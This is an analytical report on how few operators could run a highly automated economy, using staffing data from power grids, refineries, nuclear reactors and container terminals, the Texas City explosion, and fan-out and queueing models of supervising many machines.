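# How few people could run a highly automated economy, and what follows for coups, insider threats and accountability

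## What counts as the crew of an economy

An economy in which machines and AI systems do most of the work still needs some people to start, stop, repair and guard the machines. How few people could do this is a question of engineering and staffing, but also of power, because anyone who commands those people or wins them over controls much of what everyone else lives on. Nobody has measured the number, so anyone who wants a total for a whole economy must calculate it from industries that publish their staffing. Electricity is a good place to start because almost everything else depends on it.

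About 43,700 people in the United States ran power plants or directed the flow of electricity in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*. That is about one person in 8,000 in a country of roughly 340 million. About 29,800 of them ran non-nuclear plants, 5,200 ran nuclear reactors, and 8,600 were distributors and dispatchers, who route current from the plants to substations and on to users. All of them are operators in the sense used here, people who can start, stop or change an automated process, on site or remotely. A small group already holds the controls of a system everyone depends on, and this did not require recent advances in AI.

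### Three ways to count

Even 43,700 overstates how many people are at the controls on a given night. Control rooms are organized into posts, which are positions that somebody must fill on every shift. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so one post takes at least 4.2 employees, or about five after allowing for leave, sickness and training. Dividing 43,700 by five gives a shift crew, meaning the people on duty at a given moment, of fewer than 9,000 across the whole country. This estimate counts every job as shift work, which is typical of the occupation but surely not true of all of it.

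The site crew is larger because it includes everyone who works to run a site, across all shifts, including the mechanics and guards. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review*, Claire Mersol (2026) divided employment by the number of establishments for each type of electricity generation in 2025. She got 192 jobs for nuclear, 39.4 for fossil fuel, 16.8 for wind, 12.2 for hydropower and 6.3 for solar. An establishment is a business location and may be an office, so these averages probably understate the crew of a reactor site. Even without automation, the size of a country's crew depends a good deal on its choice of fuel.

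*Employment for Utilities*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, puts jobs in electricity generation, transmission and distribution at 420,600 in 2025. (The figure for all US utilities, including gas and water, was 607,600 in April 2026.) About 30,000 operators, 69 percent of all operators, work for utilities, and they hold about one in fourteen of the electricity jobs. Most of the other workers do jobs that can't be done from a control room. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Utilities* lists 60,620 power-line installers and repairers in the sector in 2024, about twice the number of operators there.

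Utilities also depend on contractors, suppliers, trainers and builders, without whom a site would eventually stop. Counts of this supporting workforce are imprecise. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) uses a survey of employers to find energy jobs that the standard statistics file under construction, manufacturing, wholesale trade or repair. MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew*, a news article on the results, gives 919,000 jobs in power generation and 1.5 million in transmission, distribution and storage, for a total of 2.4 million. That total is too high for some purposes, because the second figure includes natural gas and the survey counts any employee who spends even part of the time on the energy side of a business. It is too low for others, because the survey omits whole layers of suppliers, such as the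 makers of the polysilicon in solar panels, and covers only establishments with employees in the United States.

The number of people who in some sense keep the electricity running ranges from fewer than 9,000 to 2.4 million, a factor of more than 250, depending on who is counted. A claim that "a few thousand people" run a country's electricity may be accurate about the shift crew but badly wrong about how long the power would last if nobody else worked.

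Britain balances its national electricity supply with a small shift crew. The staffing plan of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public corporation that operates the British transmission grid, budgets for the equivalent of 120 full-time employees in real-time control room operations in the year to March 2027 (NESO 2026). If each post takes five people to staff around the clock, about 24 are on duty at a time, or fewer if some of the 120 work office hours. The team that matches generation to demand had four members during the 2020 lockdown, according to one of them, Dimple Shastri, in NESO's *A day in the life of an Assistant National Balancing Engineer*. Two were assistant engineers, one handling generators in the north of the country and the other those in the south. In *Future of GB's Electricity National Control Centre*, a post from before 2025, Julian Leslie, then head of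 national control, put the control room's workload at around 200 instructions an hour, with 300 to 400 generators taking part in the balancing market.

Those four people handle only the last four hours before British electricity is delivered. NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes a strategy team that plans the period from 24 hours to four hours ahead, and forecasters who start on a day's demand weeks in advance. The network company National Grid has a separate control centre for switching high-voltage equipment remotely, where engineers watch over 300 substations and 7,000 kilometres of overhead line, according to its *Our control centre*. The power stations have crews too. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK Energy in Brief 2026* (2026) counts 170,358 direct jobs in the UK energy industries in 2025, of which 63 percent, or about 107,000, were in electricity.

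### What a minimum has to specify

A minimum crew is the smallest number of people who can keep a system working for a stated time, at a stated level of output and with a stated risk of failure. Nobody can say which of these figures is the minimum crew for the British grid until all three conditions are set. If any of them is missing, almost any number can be defended.

The effect of time is the easiest to see. The people already in the room may be enough for a few quiet hours. In NESO's *A Christmas Day in the Life of a National Balancing Engineer*, Bernard Mitchell, another of the balancing engineers, called Christmas Day one of the easier shifts, since demand follows nearly the same curve every year and the planners have worked through every minute beforehand. But the weekday rota he described has three shifts, so covering a full day takes two more sets of people. A crew can cover absences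 for some weeks by working longer, as Shastri did during the lockdown, when he worked many extra hours for colleagues who were isolating. It can't do that for ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 3,400 openings a year among American operators up to 2035, nearly 8 percent of the group, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. A new operator typically needs several years to become fully competent, so a minimum crew for a decade has to include trainees and people to teach them.

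Crew size depends on the number of posts to fill, which changes only in steps as output changes. A country willing to live on less electricity could manage with fewer operators if it closed whole power stations, but a station running at half load still needs someone at the controls. Lower demand can even add to the work. When British demand fell to as much as 20 percent below normal in 2020, Shastri's work became busier, because low demand combined with high wind and solar output made the grid harder to keep steady.

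Risk is the hardest of the three to pin down because it is rarely given as a number. For equipment, there is at least a rule. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* explains that NESO's licence requires it to hold enough backup power to cover the loss of the largest single source feeding the system at the time. More backup would be safer, but consumers would have to pay for it. Staffing is settled in budget meetings instead. Planning for 2026–27, NESO identified a need for 30 additional roles to "mitigate the increasing risk in operating the electricity system". An internal review cut the 30 to 19, and an efficiency target cut that to 16. Either 30 or 16 extra roles could be called the minimum, depending on how much risk is acceptable, but the plan doesn't give the probability of something going wrong with either number. NESO does acknowledge in the plan that System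 Operations may need more money later. Since NESO knows its own control room well and still settles its staffing by negotiation, outside estimates of a minimum crew should have wide margins.

### Needed or merely employed

Payrolls are a poor guide to how many people are needed, because they can overstate or understate the number. Much of an operator's value lies in dealing with exceptions, which are events that the automation cannot handle and passes to a person. The British grid's frequency has to stay close to 50 hertz, and some power stations adjust their output automatically to keep it there. In the procedure Shastri described, if the frequency still rose to 50.15 hertz, the northern and southern engineers each had to take 150 megawatts off the system, simultaneously and independently, and then another 150 each if that was not enough. Someone who watched the control room only when the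 grid was stable might wrongly conclude that one engineer was enough.

NESO's *A day in the life of* profiles Mark Jones, one of four engineers who spent their working days preparing to restart the grid after a complete shutdown, which Britain had never experienced. They are an extreme case because the country could have done without them on any ordinary day. Whether they belong in the minimum crew depends on the time period and level of risk one chooses.

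Any large organisation also employs people whose absence would not affect the machines for a long while. NESO plans for 2,936 full-time equivalents in 2026–27, including 35 in external affairs and 31 in the legal department. It added two people to its information rights and data team after handling 333 requests for information in a year. A public body under the rule of law needs this work, but a government that had stopped caring about the law could dispense with most of these people and still have electricity. A crew that is minimal in the engineering sense therefore lacks many of the people who keep an institution answerable.

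A good deal of any payroll also goes to building the future system. Running an economy means maintaining its current output, including repairs and replacements, while expanding it means adding capacity. Under NESO's plan, 460 full-time equivalents work in system operations, 457 in strategic planning and 199 on new grid connections, so planning and connections staff together outnumber operations staff by more than 40 percent. American figures also mix the two kinds of work. Electricity employment in the FRED series fell from 550,200 in 1990 to 380,600 in 2021, then rose by 40,000 in four years, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of operators to fall by 4 percent between 2025 and 2035. At least part of the recent hiring is for growth. According to MyChesCo, the Department of Energy attributed the demand for grid workers partly to data centres, new industrial load and electrification.

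An economy that is not growing could therefore manage with fewer people than one that is, though the saving is smaller than it looks. Power lines and turbines wear out, and replacing a substation takes much the same skills as building one. If a country dismissed all its builders, its equipment would deteriorate, and after some years the country would be short of the people needed to replace it.

### Operating, owning and commanding

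Operating a system, owning it and having the right to give it orders are different things, and British electricity separates them unusually clearly. NESO's engineers decide from minute to minute which power stations should produce more and which less, but NESO owns none of the pylons and cables, which belong to the transmission owners. NESO itself belongs to the Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero, as NESO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) sets out, but it operates independently of the government, and the minister does not operate the controls. Parliament set NESO's duties in the Energy Act 2023, and a regulator, Ofgem, oversees it.

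The engineer has two kinds of power that are easy to confuse. Where equipment responds automatically to the control room, the engineer operates it. Where a crew at the power station carries out the engineer's instructions, the engineer is giving orders, which the crew could in principle refuse. Automation turns the second kind of power into the first. Each time, there is one fewer group of people between a decision and its effect, though the organisation chart need not change and ownership may stay the same. An owner can dismiss an operator, but that is of limited use if a replacement needs years of training, and an operator can shut down a plant without having the right to do so.

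The number of people in that chain matters politically because rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders. A government that wants to cut off the power to a rebellious city needs dispatchers to open the breakers, and they may refuse, delay or warn the city. If an order takes thousands of people to carry out, the ruler has to keep them all loyal, paid or afraid. Having to control only a few dozen would be easier, which is one reason people fear that AI could make coups easier. Those few dozen may also be very hard to replace, which would give them leverage over the ruler that no single clerk or soldier had in a larger apparatus. An economy's operator class is everyone who operates its essential systems, considered as a political group. In the United States, it includes 43,700 people in electricity. It is unclear whether they would ever act as a group, since they work for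 many different employers at scattered sites, and only 17.8 percent of US utility workers belonged to a union in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

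## Control rooms: posts, shifts and emergencies in refineries and reactors

Oil refineries and nuclear power stations automated most of their routine control long before recent advances in AI, so their staffing gives some idea of what is left for people when machines do nearly all the ordinary work. The number of operators at a plant depends on the number of posts on each shift and the relief factor, which is the number of employees it takes to keep one post filled around the clock.

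### From posts to people

The rough figure of five employees per post depends on how much time people spend away from the controls. In *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats 2,080 hours as a full-time year. Suppose leave, sickness and training take up 280 of them, or 35 eight-hour days. Each employee is then available for 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 ÷ 1,800, or about 4.9 people.

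The 280 hours are an assumption. If each employee needs another 200 hours for leave and training, which is reasonable for a job that requires regular simulator practice, the relief factor rises to 5.5. Either way, removing a post saves about five jobs, while making a post easier saves none unless the operator can take on so much of a colleague's work that the plant can cut the colleague's post.

### Larger units, fewer posts

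In 2001 the consultancy Solomon Associates compared the staffing of Petro-Canada's Montreal refinery, which could process 105,000 barrels of crude oil a day, with that of similar refineries. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Montreal refinery staffing analysis*, Montreal had nearly the same number of people per post as its peers but significantly more posts on each shift. Solomon suspected the layout was responsible, because Montreal ran units in parallel where another refinery might have had a single large one.

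Solomon checked this against its database for two kinds of unit. An atmospheric distillation unit separates crude oil into fractions by their boiling points, and a fluid catalytic cracker breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. In each case Solomon compared a small unit with one of three times the capacity. The posts per shift were as follows, with the middle column simply three times the first:

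| | One small unit | Three small units | One unit of triple size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric distillation | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Catalytic cracking | 3.1 | 9.3 | 4.9 |

For the same capacity, the large unit needs about half as many posts. Fractional posts make sense if an operator can divide a shift between units. If posts grow as a power of capacity, the exponent is ln(2.2/1.4) ÷ ln 3, or 0.41, for distillation and 0.42 for cracking. Doubling a unit's capacity would then add only about a third to its posts. Each exponent rests on two sizes of unit, so extending the curve to a plant ten times as large would be unwise. The general pattern is still plausible, because a large unit has bigger pumps and valves than a small one but not many more of them, so an operator probably has about as much to watch.

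With a relief factor of 4.9, three small distillation units and three small crackers would take 66 operators, while one large unit of each would take 35. A country could therefore employ considerably fewer operators by building bigger plants, without any advance in automation. Each remaining operator would control more of the country's fuel, and more of it would stop when a unit broke down.

Solomon's figures come from an exercise in raising profits. Oil & Gas Journal's *Canadian refiner uses improvement program to increase refining profits* (2005), by a Petro-Canada adviser and a Solomon vice-president, describes a campaign to add 150 million Canadian dollars of profit in nine months, with lower staffing among the results. Solomon expected to have to persuade operators and union officials that its targets were safe. These benchmarks show how few people other refineries employ, which may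 differ from how many they need. Managers have kept refineries running during strikes, so some refineries may be overstaffed, while others may have too few people and have so far avoided accidents by luck.

United Refining, an American company, says in AFPM's *Question 61*, part of a technical question-and-answer series from the refiners' trade association, that five operators run its cracker on each shift. Two are usually inside at the controls, while three walk around the unit. The same five also look after several neighbouring installations, including a boiler, several cooling towers and a sulphuric acid alkylation unit, so their number isn't directly comparable with Solomon's. Keeping the five posts filled takes about 25 employees. Better control-room software would not replace the 15 who work mainly outdoors.

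In May 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 33,160 refinery operators, pump system operators and gaugers (who measure the oil in tanks) in the United States. Only about half of them work in refineries. In May 2023, 17,310 of 33,360 worked in petroleum and coal products manufacturing, which is mostly refining. If that share still held in 2025, the industry had about 17,200 operators, enough for some 3,500 posts. American refineries can process around 18 million barrels a day, or roughly 5,000 for each operator on duty. The estimate leaves out mechanics, engineers and all other refinery staff, and operators made up only 16 percent of the industry's workforce in 2023.

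The occupation shrank by more than a quarter between 2008 and 2025, although refining capacity did not fall. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008* lists 45,710 operators, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 38,700 in May 2017. The survey does not track small changes over time reliably, and closures of small refineries may explain as much of the decline as automation does. But companies seem to have cut operators faster than the rest of their staff, since the number of these operators in petroleum and coal products manufacturing fell by 15 percent between 2017 and 2023, while the industry's total employment, calculated from the operators' share of it, fell by only about 4 percent.

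The same 2025 survey counted 128,490 operators of water and wastewater plants, almost four times the number in the petroleum occupation. Water treatment is no harder than refining, but it takes place in thousands of local plants, many of them small.

### Staffing for the worst hour

Most of the time, the control system could do nearly all of a refinery crew's work alone. The company pays for the full crew because of the few hours when it couldn't, so the average workload over a year doesn't explain why a plant has the posts it does.

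Around 2000 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, saw chemical companies cutting their operating teams and worried that the remaining staff could not control an emergency. It commissioned the consultancy Entec to develop a method for checking whether they could. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) sets out that method.

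The assessment starts from possible accidents, including the ones with the worst consequences and the ones that would give operators the most work. For each, the assessors record who is controlling the process, where those people are when the trouble starts, who could come to help and how much time there is. The time depends on details such as where a leak is and which way the wind is blowing. A site may have to assess the same accident twice, once for a weekday and once for a night or weekend, when fewer people are around. The assessors then ask whether the crew could detect the problem, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state in time.

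They do this with eight decision trees made up of yes-or-no questions. One tree covers control rooms that are sometimes empty. The assessors compare the longest time the operator spends away with the shortest time in which an accident could become unrecoverable. They also ask what would happen if the operator fell over while outside, and whether a pager, an external alarm or another person would reliably raise the alert. Other questions concern distractions. An operator who is trying to save the plant should not also have to phone the fire brigade, so someone else has to be there to do it.

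The second half of the method covers factors a headcount would miss, such as fatigue, training and whether operators feel free to shut down the plant despite the cost. Assessors grade the site on a scale for each. On the training scale, new operators at a site with the bottom grade learn informally from colleagues, while every operator at a site near the top regularly practises responding to major accidents on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise.

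In a trial at a site that handled toxic gas, the method showed that if a leak or something else incapacitated the control room's lone night operator, nobody might notice the alarms. The assessors also considered a contractor who caused a leak, ran to the control room to report it and found nobody there, because the operator was out in the plant. Only current operators felt able to answer the detailed questions. Colleagues who had worked in the control room a few years earlier said they were no longer close enough to it, which suggests that former operators would be of limited use as an emergency reserve.

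Brabazon and Conlin's method tests whether a proposed crew is too small, but they say explicitly that it does not calculate a minimum. A company could presumably test smaller and smaller crews until one failed, but the answer would hold only for that equipment and those accidents. Instead of hiring, a site that fails can move tasks to other people, change its procedures or buy better controls. It can also accept more interruptions by shutting down after a fault that a larger team would have corrected while the plant kept running. Brabazon and Conlin had heard anecdotes of this happening. Across a whole economy, the same trade would mean that smaller crews could still be safe, but supplies would be less reliable.

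Researchers found little evidence that thin crews had caused past accidents. They suspected that one reason was that investigators took staffing as given and blamed equipment, procedures or operator error. Better evidence came from experiments connected with the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland and the Halden laboratory in Norway, which put crews of different sizes through five simulated emergencies. Larger crews did better with conventional displays, which left them to piece together the data, but an extra person made little difference with advanced displays. Contrary to what vendors had assumed, the computerised displays increased the operators' workload, most of all in small crews.

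The Energy Institute's user guide *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) extended the method to automated plant, and HSE, on its *Human factors* pages, still calls the original report essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting part of an isomerisation unit, which makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. For three hours liquid flowed into a tall distillation tower and none flowed out. The tower overfilled, and the escaping hydrocarbons caught fire. The final report by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), published two years later, is probably the most detailed public account of what can happen when a plant has enough staff for a normal day but not for a difficult one.

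A single board operator ran three units from the computerised control board. BP had estimated that they took 10.5 hours of work in a 12-hour shift when everything was running steadily, and he also had to manage the start-up. The CSB cites a study in which workload more than doubled when a process was upset. If the three units took equal shares of the 10.5 hours and the start-up only doubled the work on one of them, he would have had 14 hours of work to do in a 12-hour shift.

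Other people who could have helped him were busy or absent. The day supervisor left in the morning for a family emergency, and BP sent no replacement who knew the unit. The lead operator had experience at the board, but he was organising contractors and training two new operators. Two technicians who knew the unit were working elsewhere in the refinery.

About 16 minutes before the explosion, the board operator's indicator showed the liquid in the tower at 7.9 feet and falling, when it was really at 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed, and the sight glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read. Flow into the unit and flow out of it appeared on different screens, so the mismatch was easy to miss.

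He was also probably exhausted. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days and was sleeping five to six hours a night. The CSB estimated that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep in total. Three of his colleagues had gone 31, 33 and 37 days without a day off. Long hours lower the relief factor. Someone who works 84 hours a week covers half of the week's 168 hours, so on this schedule each post took two people instead of five. Operators and maintenance workers at the refinery had also averaged 27 percent overtime over the previous four years, which would lower the relief factor from 4.9 to 3.8. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, there was no federal safety regulation or industry guideline on fatigue, and the agency recommended that the American Petroleum Institute write a standard.

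A decade of cost cuts, based partly on Solomon's benchmarks, left a single post at the board. In 1994 Amoco, which owned the refinery before its merger with BP, compared its staffing with Solomon's figures and concluded that it could save $22 million to $33 million by cutting 18 percent of the jobs at Texas City and at a refinery in Indiana. That would match the first-quartile average. A cut of 31 percent would match the best in the class and save $42 million to $61 million, but it would leave crews large enough only for normal operations, with nobody in reserve for emergency shutdowns or absences. In 1999 BP cut fixed costs by nearly 25 percent and merged the board operator posts for two of the three units. It added the third unit to the merged post when it built that unit in 2001.

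BP's internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 called for a second board operator during start-ups and shutdowns. Five months before the explosion, an experienced supervisor told management that running all three units safely took two people. Management assigned a second operator only for certain stages of a start-up, and not for the section of the unit that exploded.

A second operator might not have prevented the disaster, since both would have seen the same false level reading. The flow meters could have revealed the problem, but only to someone who had time to compare the flow in with the flow out and knew that the comparison mattered.

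### Reactor crews

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies a test much like Entec's. Its inspectors, following the guide *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation*, look for enough qualified people to stay in control "under all foreseeable circumstances". The operating company has to show how many that is.

In the United States, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule 10 CFR 50.54(m) requires four licensed people on site for a single operating reactor: two operators and two senior operators, who are licensed to direct the operators. Two reactors running from a shared control room require five. Whenever a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed person must be at the controls. With a relief factor of 4.9 employees per round-the-clock post, a single reactor needs about 20 licensed employees and a pair with a shared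 control room needs about 25.

Utilities employ many more operators than the legal minimum. The country has about 5,200 reactor operators and roughly 94 reactors, or about 55 operators per reactor. That is enough to fill 11 posts at each reactor around the clock, almost three times the legal minimum for a plant with one reactor. Some of the difference may come from trainees and from operators who work outside the control room. Still, using the legal minimum as a reactor's crew size would badly underestimate the number of operators.

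NuScale Power, an American company, designed a power station in which one control room runs up to twelve small reactors, or modules. The NRC's staffing table stops at three reactors, so NuScale had to justify its own crew size. The NRC first accepted six licensed operators for all twelve modules, and in 2021 it accepted a plan for three. NuScale had tested crews in a simulator, but the design mattered at least as much, because the modules can shut down and cool themselves without electricity or any action by the operators. An emergency therefore doesn't create the sudden burst of work that it does in a conventional control room.

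Three people would run NuScale's twelve reactors, but the reactors are small, so the control room would need about as many people per megawatt as a conventional one. In the version that the NRC certified, each module produces about 50 megawatts, so all twelve produce about 600. That would be five people per 1,000 megawatts, compared with four licensed people at a typical large American reactor, which produces around 1,000 megawatts. With the company's later 77-megawatt modules, NuScale's figure would drop to a little over three.

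The NRC has also worked on separate rules, known as Part 53, for advanced reactors. The version it proposed in October 2024 replaced the fixed table with a staffing plan for each design. Operators of reactors that could get through accidents without human help would no longer need individual NRC licences. The current table specifies people on site, so a company that wanted to run a small reactor from another city would need an exemption or a different rule. In 2020 the NRC's staff listed remote and autonomous operation of very small reactors among unsettled policy questions. Remote operation appeals to companies because a single crew might serve several sites that could not each justify a full crew.

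### The work that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators are left with the other tasks, and also have to watch the automatic system and take control when it fails.

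Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Checking a computer's decisions is harder still, because companies usually install computers to take account of more variables, or respond faster, than a person could.

Taking manual control of a plant requires skills that operators acquire by running the process themselves and lose when they stop. It also requires a sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge described operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time. She suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have these skills.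 She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

The evidence from Texas City supports her point. New board operators learned mostly on the job, so they learned the daily routine and went through a start-up only if one happened to be scheduled during their training. BP did not teach board operators about the danger of overfilling a tower, and they had no simulator. Between 1998 and 2004 BP halved the training budget for its sites in the area and cut the training staff from 28 to eight. After the explosion, the head of the training department wrote that the accident would cost enough to buy several simulators for every unit in the refinery.

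Brabazon and Conlin report an experiment by Endsley and Kaber on which parts of the job a computer should take over. In normal operation, performance was best when the person chose what to do and the computer carried it out. Operators did worse when the computer also helped with the thinking. The experiment dates from 1999, and much better software might change the result. Still, it suggests that an operator whose main job is to approve a machine's suggestions may be a weaker safeguard than the staffing plan assumes.

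Bainbridge's argument is weaker for a plant that can always reach a safe state by itself, as NuScale's design is meant to. The crew can then spend hours diagnosing the fault, or phone an expert. But a plant that has shut itself down produces nothing until somebody restarts it, and restarting is a rare, largely manual task, the kind an unpractised crew is likely to do worst. A minimum crew that could keep every plant safe might therefore still be unable to restart them all after a widespread failure.

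### AI at the controls

Several Japanese plants have gone further than conventional automation. The oil company ENEOS (2023) announced that AI had been running a unit at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2023. The unit extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS developed the system with the AI company Preferred Networks and reported that it was more economical and efficient than manual operation. In January 2024 the two companies began continuous autonomous operation of a crude distillation unit at the same refinery (ENEOS, 2024), the type of unit that had 1.4 to 2.2 posts in Solomon's data. The AI follows 24 operating variables and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation of crude oil* (2024).

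An ENEOS Materials chemical plant controls a distillation column with an algorithm from Yokogawa, a control equipment company. The algorithm learned the task by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant officially adopted the system after a trial of almost a year. A later Yokogawa article, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes it as a normal part of the plant's operation.

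None of these companies appears to have announced that the AI removed a post. Preferred Networks (2024) said the purpose was safer, more stable operation that depends less on each technician's skill. That changes operators' daily work and could weaken the crew in the way Bainbridge feared. Both companies say that running such units required people with years of experience. If the AI handles steady operation, it isn't clear how new operators will gain that experience.

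The possible savings in staff are also smaller than the word "autonomous" suggests. At United Refining's cracker, an AI that replaced both inside operators would still leave the three who walk around the unit, cutting the number of employees from about 25 to 15. If the company kept one person inside for start-ups and exceptions, the AI would save one post, or five jobs. Replacing the outside operators would take robots, or sensors and remotely controlled valves in places where people now check equipment and turn valves by hand.

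A company could save more by having one operator supervise many AI-run units. BP did something similar at Texas City with ordinary automation, and by its own figures one person could just about manage three units while all three ran steadily. AI that does more of the routine work would raise that number. The limit would then depend on how often two units need the operator at the same time and how long each can wait.

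## Remote supervision: how many machines one person can watch

Researchers who study how people control robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can oversee at once, and they have a formula for calculating it. The formula also applies to cranes and driverless taxis, but it gives an upper limit that real operators rarely reach.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. The time a robot can run before it needs attention is its neglect time, NT. The time a person then spends dealing with it is the interaction time, IT. Each robot takes up IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time, and the span is the inverse of that share:

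span = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose a crane in a container yard runs for 9 minutes unaided and then needs 1 minute of attention. Each crane takes up a tenth of an operator's time, so one operator's span is (9 + 1) / 1, or 10 cranes. If a crane stands still while the operator deals with it, nine of the ten are working at any moment.

Neglect time is hard to measure because people step in early when they see a robot heading for a dead end or don't trust it to get out. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore divided the time a robot stays active after each command by the interaction time. This gives the same result as the version based on neglect time if the robot keeps working while the person attends to it.

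Olsen and Wood tested the idea on simulated robots searching a maze. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, and each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use. When the robots stopped at every obstacle, a person kept an average of 1.5 going. When the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles, the average was 5.1, and it rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, lowered the average from 5.1 to 4.0. The number of robots one person can run therefore depends on the surroundings and the screen as well as on how capable the robots are.

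Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of machines, since the operator has to choose which one to help and then work out what it was doing. Olsen and Wood varied the speed of one type of robot and found that each interaction took nearly 40 percent more effort when people kept 4.4 robots going than when they kept 1.6 going. So doubling the time a machine can run alone would probably less than double the number of machines one person can watch.

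### Waiting for the operator

One operator can look after ten cranes without delay only if no two cranes need help at the same time. In practice, two sometimes will, and one of them has to wait. To estimate the effect with a simple queueing calculation, assume that a crane runs for 9 minutes on average before it needs help, that a problem takes 1 minute on average to fix, and that both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions as in the standard model. A crane stands still from the moment it needs help until the operator has fixed the problem.

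With N cranes, the probability that none needs help at a given moment is

P₀ = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − k)!] × (1/9)ᵏ, summing over k from 0 to N.

For ten cranes P₀ is 0.17. The operator is busy the other 83 percent of the time and so fixes 0.83 problems a minute. Shared among ten cranes, that is one problem per crane every 12 minutes. Nine of those minutes are work and one is help, which leaves two minutes of waiting. The same calculation for other numbers of cranes gives:

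| Cranes per operator | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Cranes working on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 min | 4.3 |
| 7 | 64% | 1.0 min | 5.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 min | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 min | 8.8 |

Ten cranes do the work of 7.5, compared with 9 in the ideal case. Five more cranes add little more than one crane's worth of work, because most of the extra crane time is spent waiting.

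An operator who is busy 83 percent of the time is also likely to make mistakes. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With a 70 percent limit, the operator could supervise seven cranes. In a simulation of several operators working together, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

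Cummings and Mitchell revised the fan-out formula to include waiting time, WT:

span = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

This counts the time a machine spends waiting as if the operator had spent it on the machine. The wait depends on the number of cranes, so the span the formula gives has to match the number of cranes used to calculate the wait. With six cranes the average wait is about 0.7 minutes, which gives a span of 9 / 1.7 + 1, or a little over six. The usable span in this example is around six or seven, well short of ten.

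Even that assumes an operator who notices every problem immediately. Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four simulated drones, and found that the drones waited longest when operators had lost track of what was happening. Counting all the waits cut the predicted span, the number of drones one person could supervise, by up to 67 percent. The span still fell by 36 percent when the drones were highly automated and the operator only handled exceptions. The same cuts would reduce a span of ten to between three and six.

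Operators can recover some of the loss by sharing their machines. If two operators share twenty cranes, the average wait falls from 2.0 minutes to 1.4, because one can help while the other is busy. Larger groups shorten the wait further, which gives companies a reason to put all their operators in one control room, even when the machines are far apart.

Sharing machines between operators doesn't help when one cause stops all the machines at once. If fog stops ten cranes and each takes the operator a minute to deal with, the last crane waits nine minutes and the average wait is 4.5 minutes. Two operators sharing twenty cranes would do no better. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) applied queueing theory to this problem for driverless taxis, using data on New York taxis and on tests of self-driving cars. It found that a fleet of 1,000 cars whose requests for help could come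 in batches of 500 would need at most one remote worker per car, and possibly far fewer. But an ordinary taxi also needs one person, so in the worst case automation might not reduce staffing at all.

### Cranes and tractors

Container terminals are a good place to look for one person supervising many machines, because they have many similar machines that repeat a few movements inside a fenced area. Quay cranes lift containers on and off ships, tractors carry them between the quay and the yard, and yard cranes stack them. In a semi-automated terminal, the yard cranes are automated but people still drive the tractors. A fully automated terminal also replaces the tractors with driverless vehicles.

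The textbook page *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, lists the posts that go with each quay crane in a conventional terminal. There are two crane operators, a signalman who guides them, four "swingmen" who direct traffic under the crane, and eight tractor drivers. The four yard cranes that serve each quay crane take another two to four people. With automation, one supervisor can manage three or four yard cranes. If the seven people around the quay crane stay in every case, the posts per quay crane on each shift are:

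| | Conventional | Semi-automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the quay crane | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Tractor drivers | 8 | 5–8 | 0 |
| Yard cranes | 2–4 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Total | 17–19 | 13–16 | about 8 |

Going from 17–19 posts to eight cuts staffing by 53 to 58 percent, which fits the textbook's estimate that automation removes 50 to 60 percent of the labour per quay crane. Most of the saving comes from eliminating the drivers, whose machines no longer need a person at all. Having each yard supervisor watch three or four cranes saves at most three posts.

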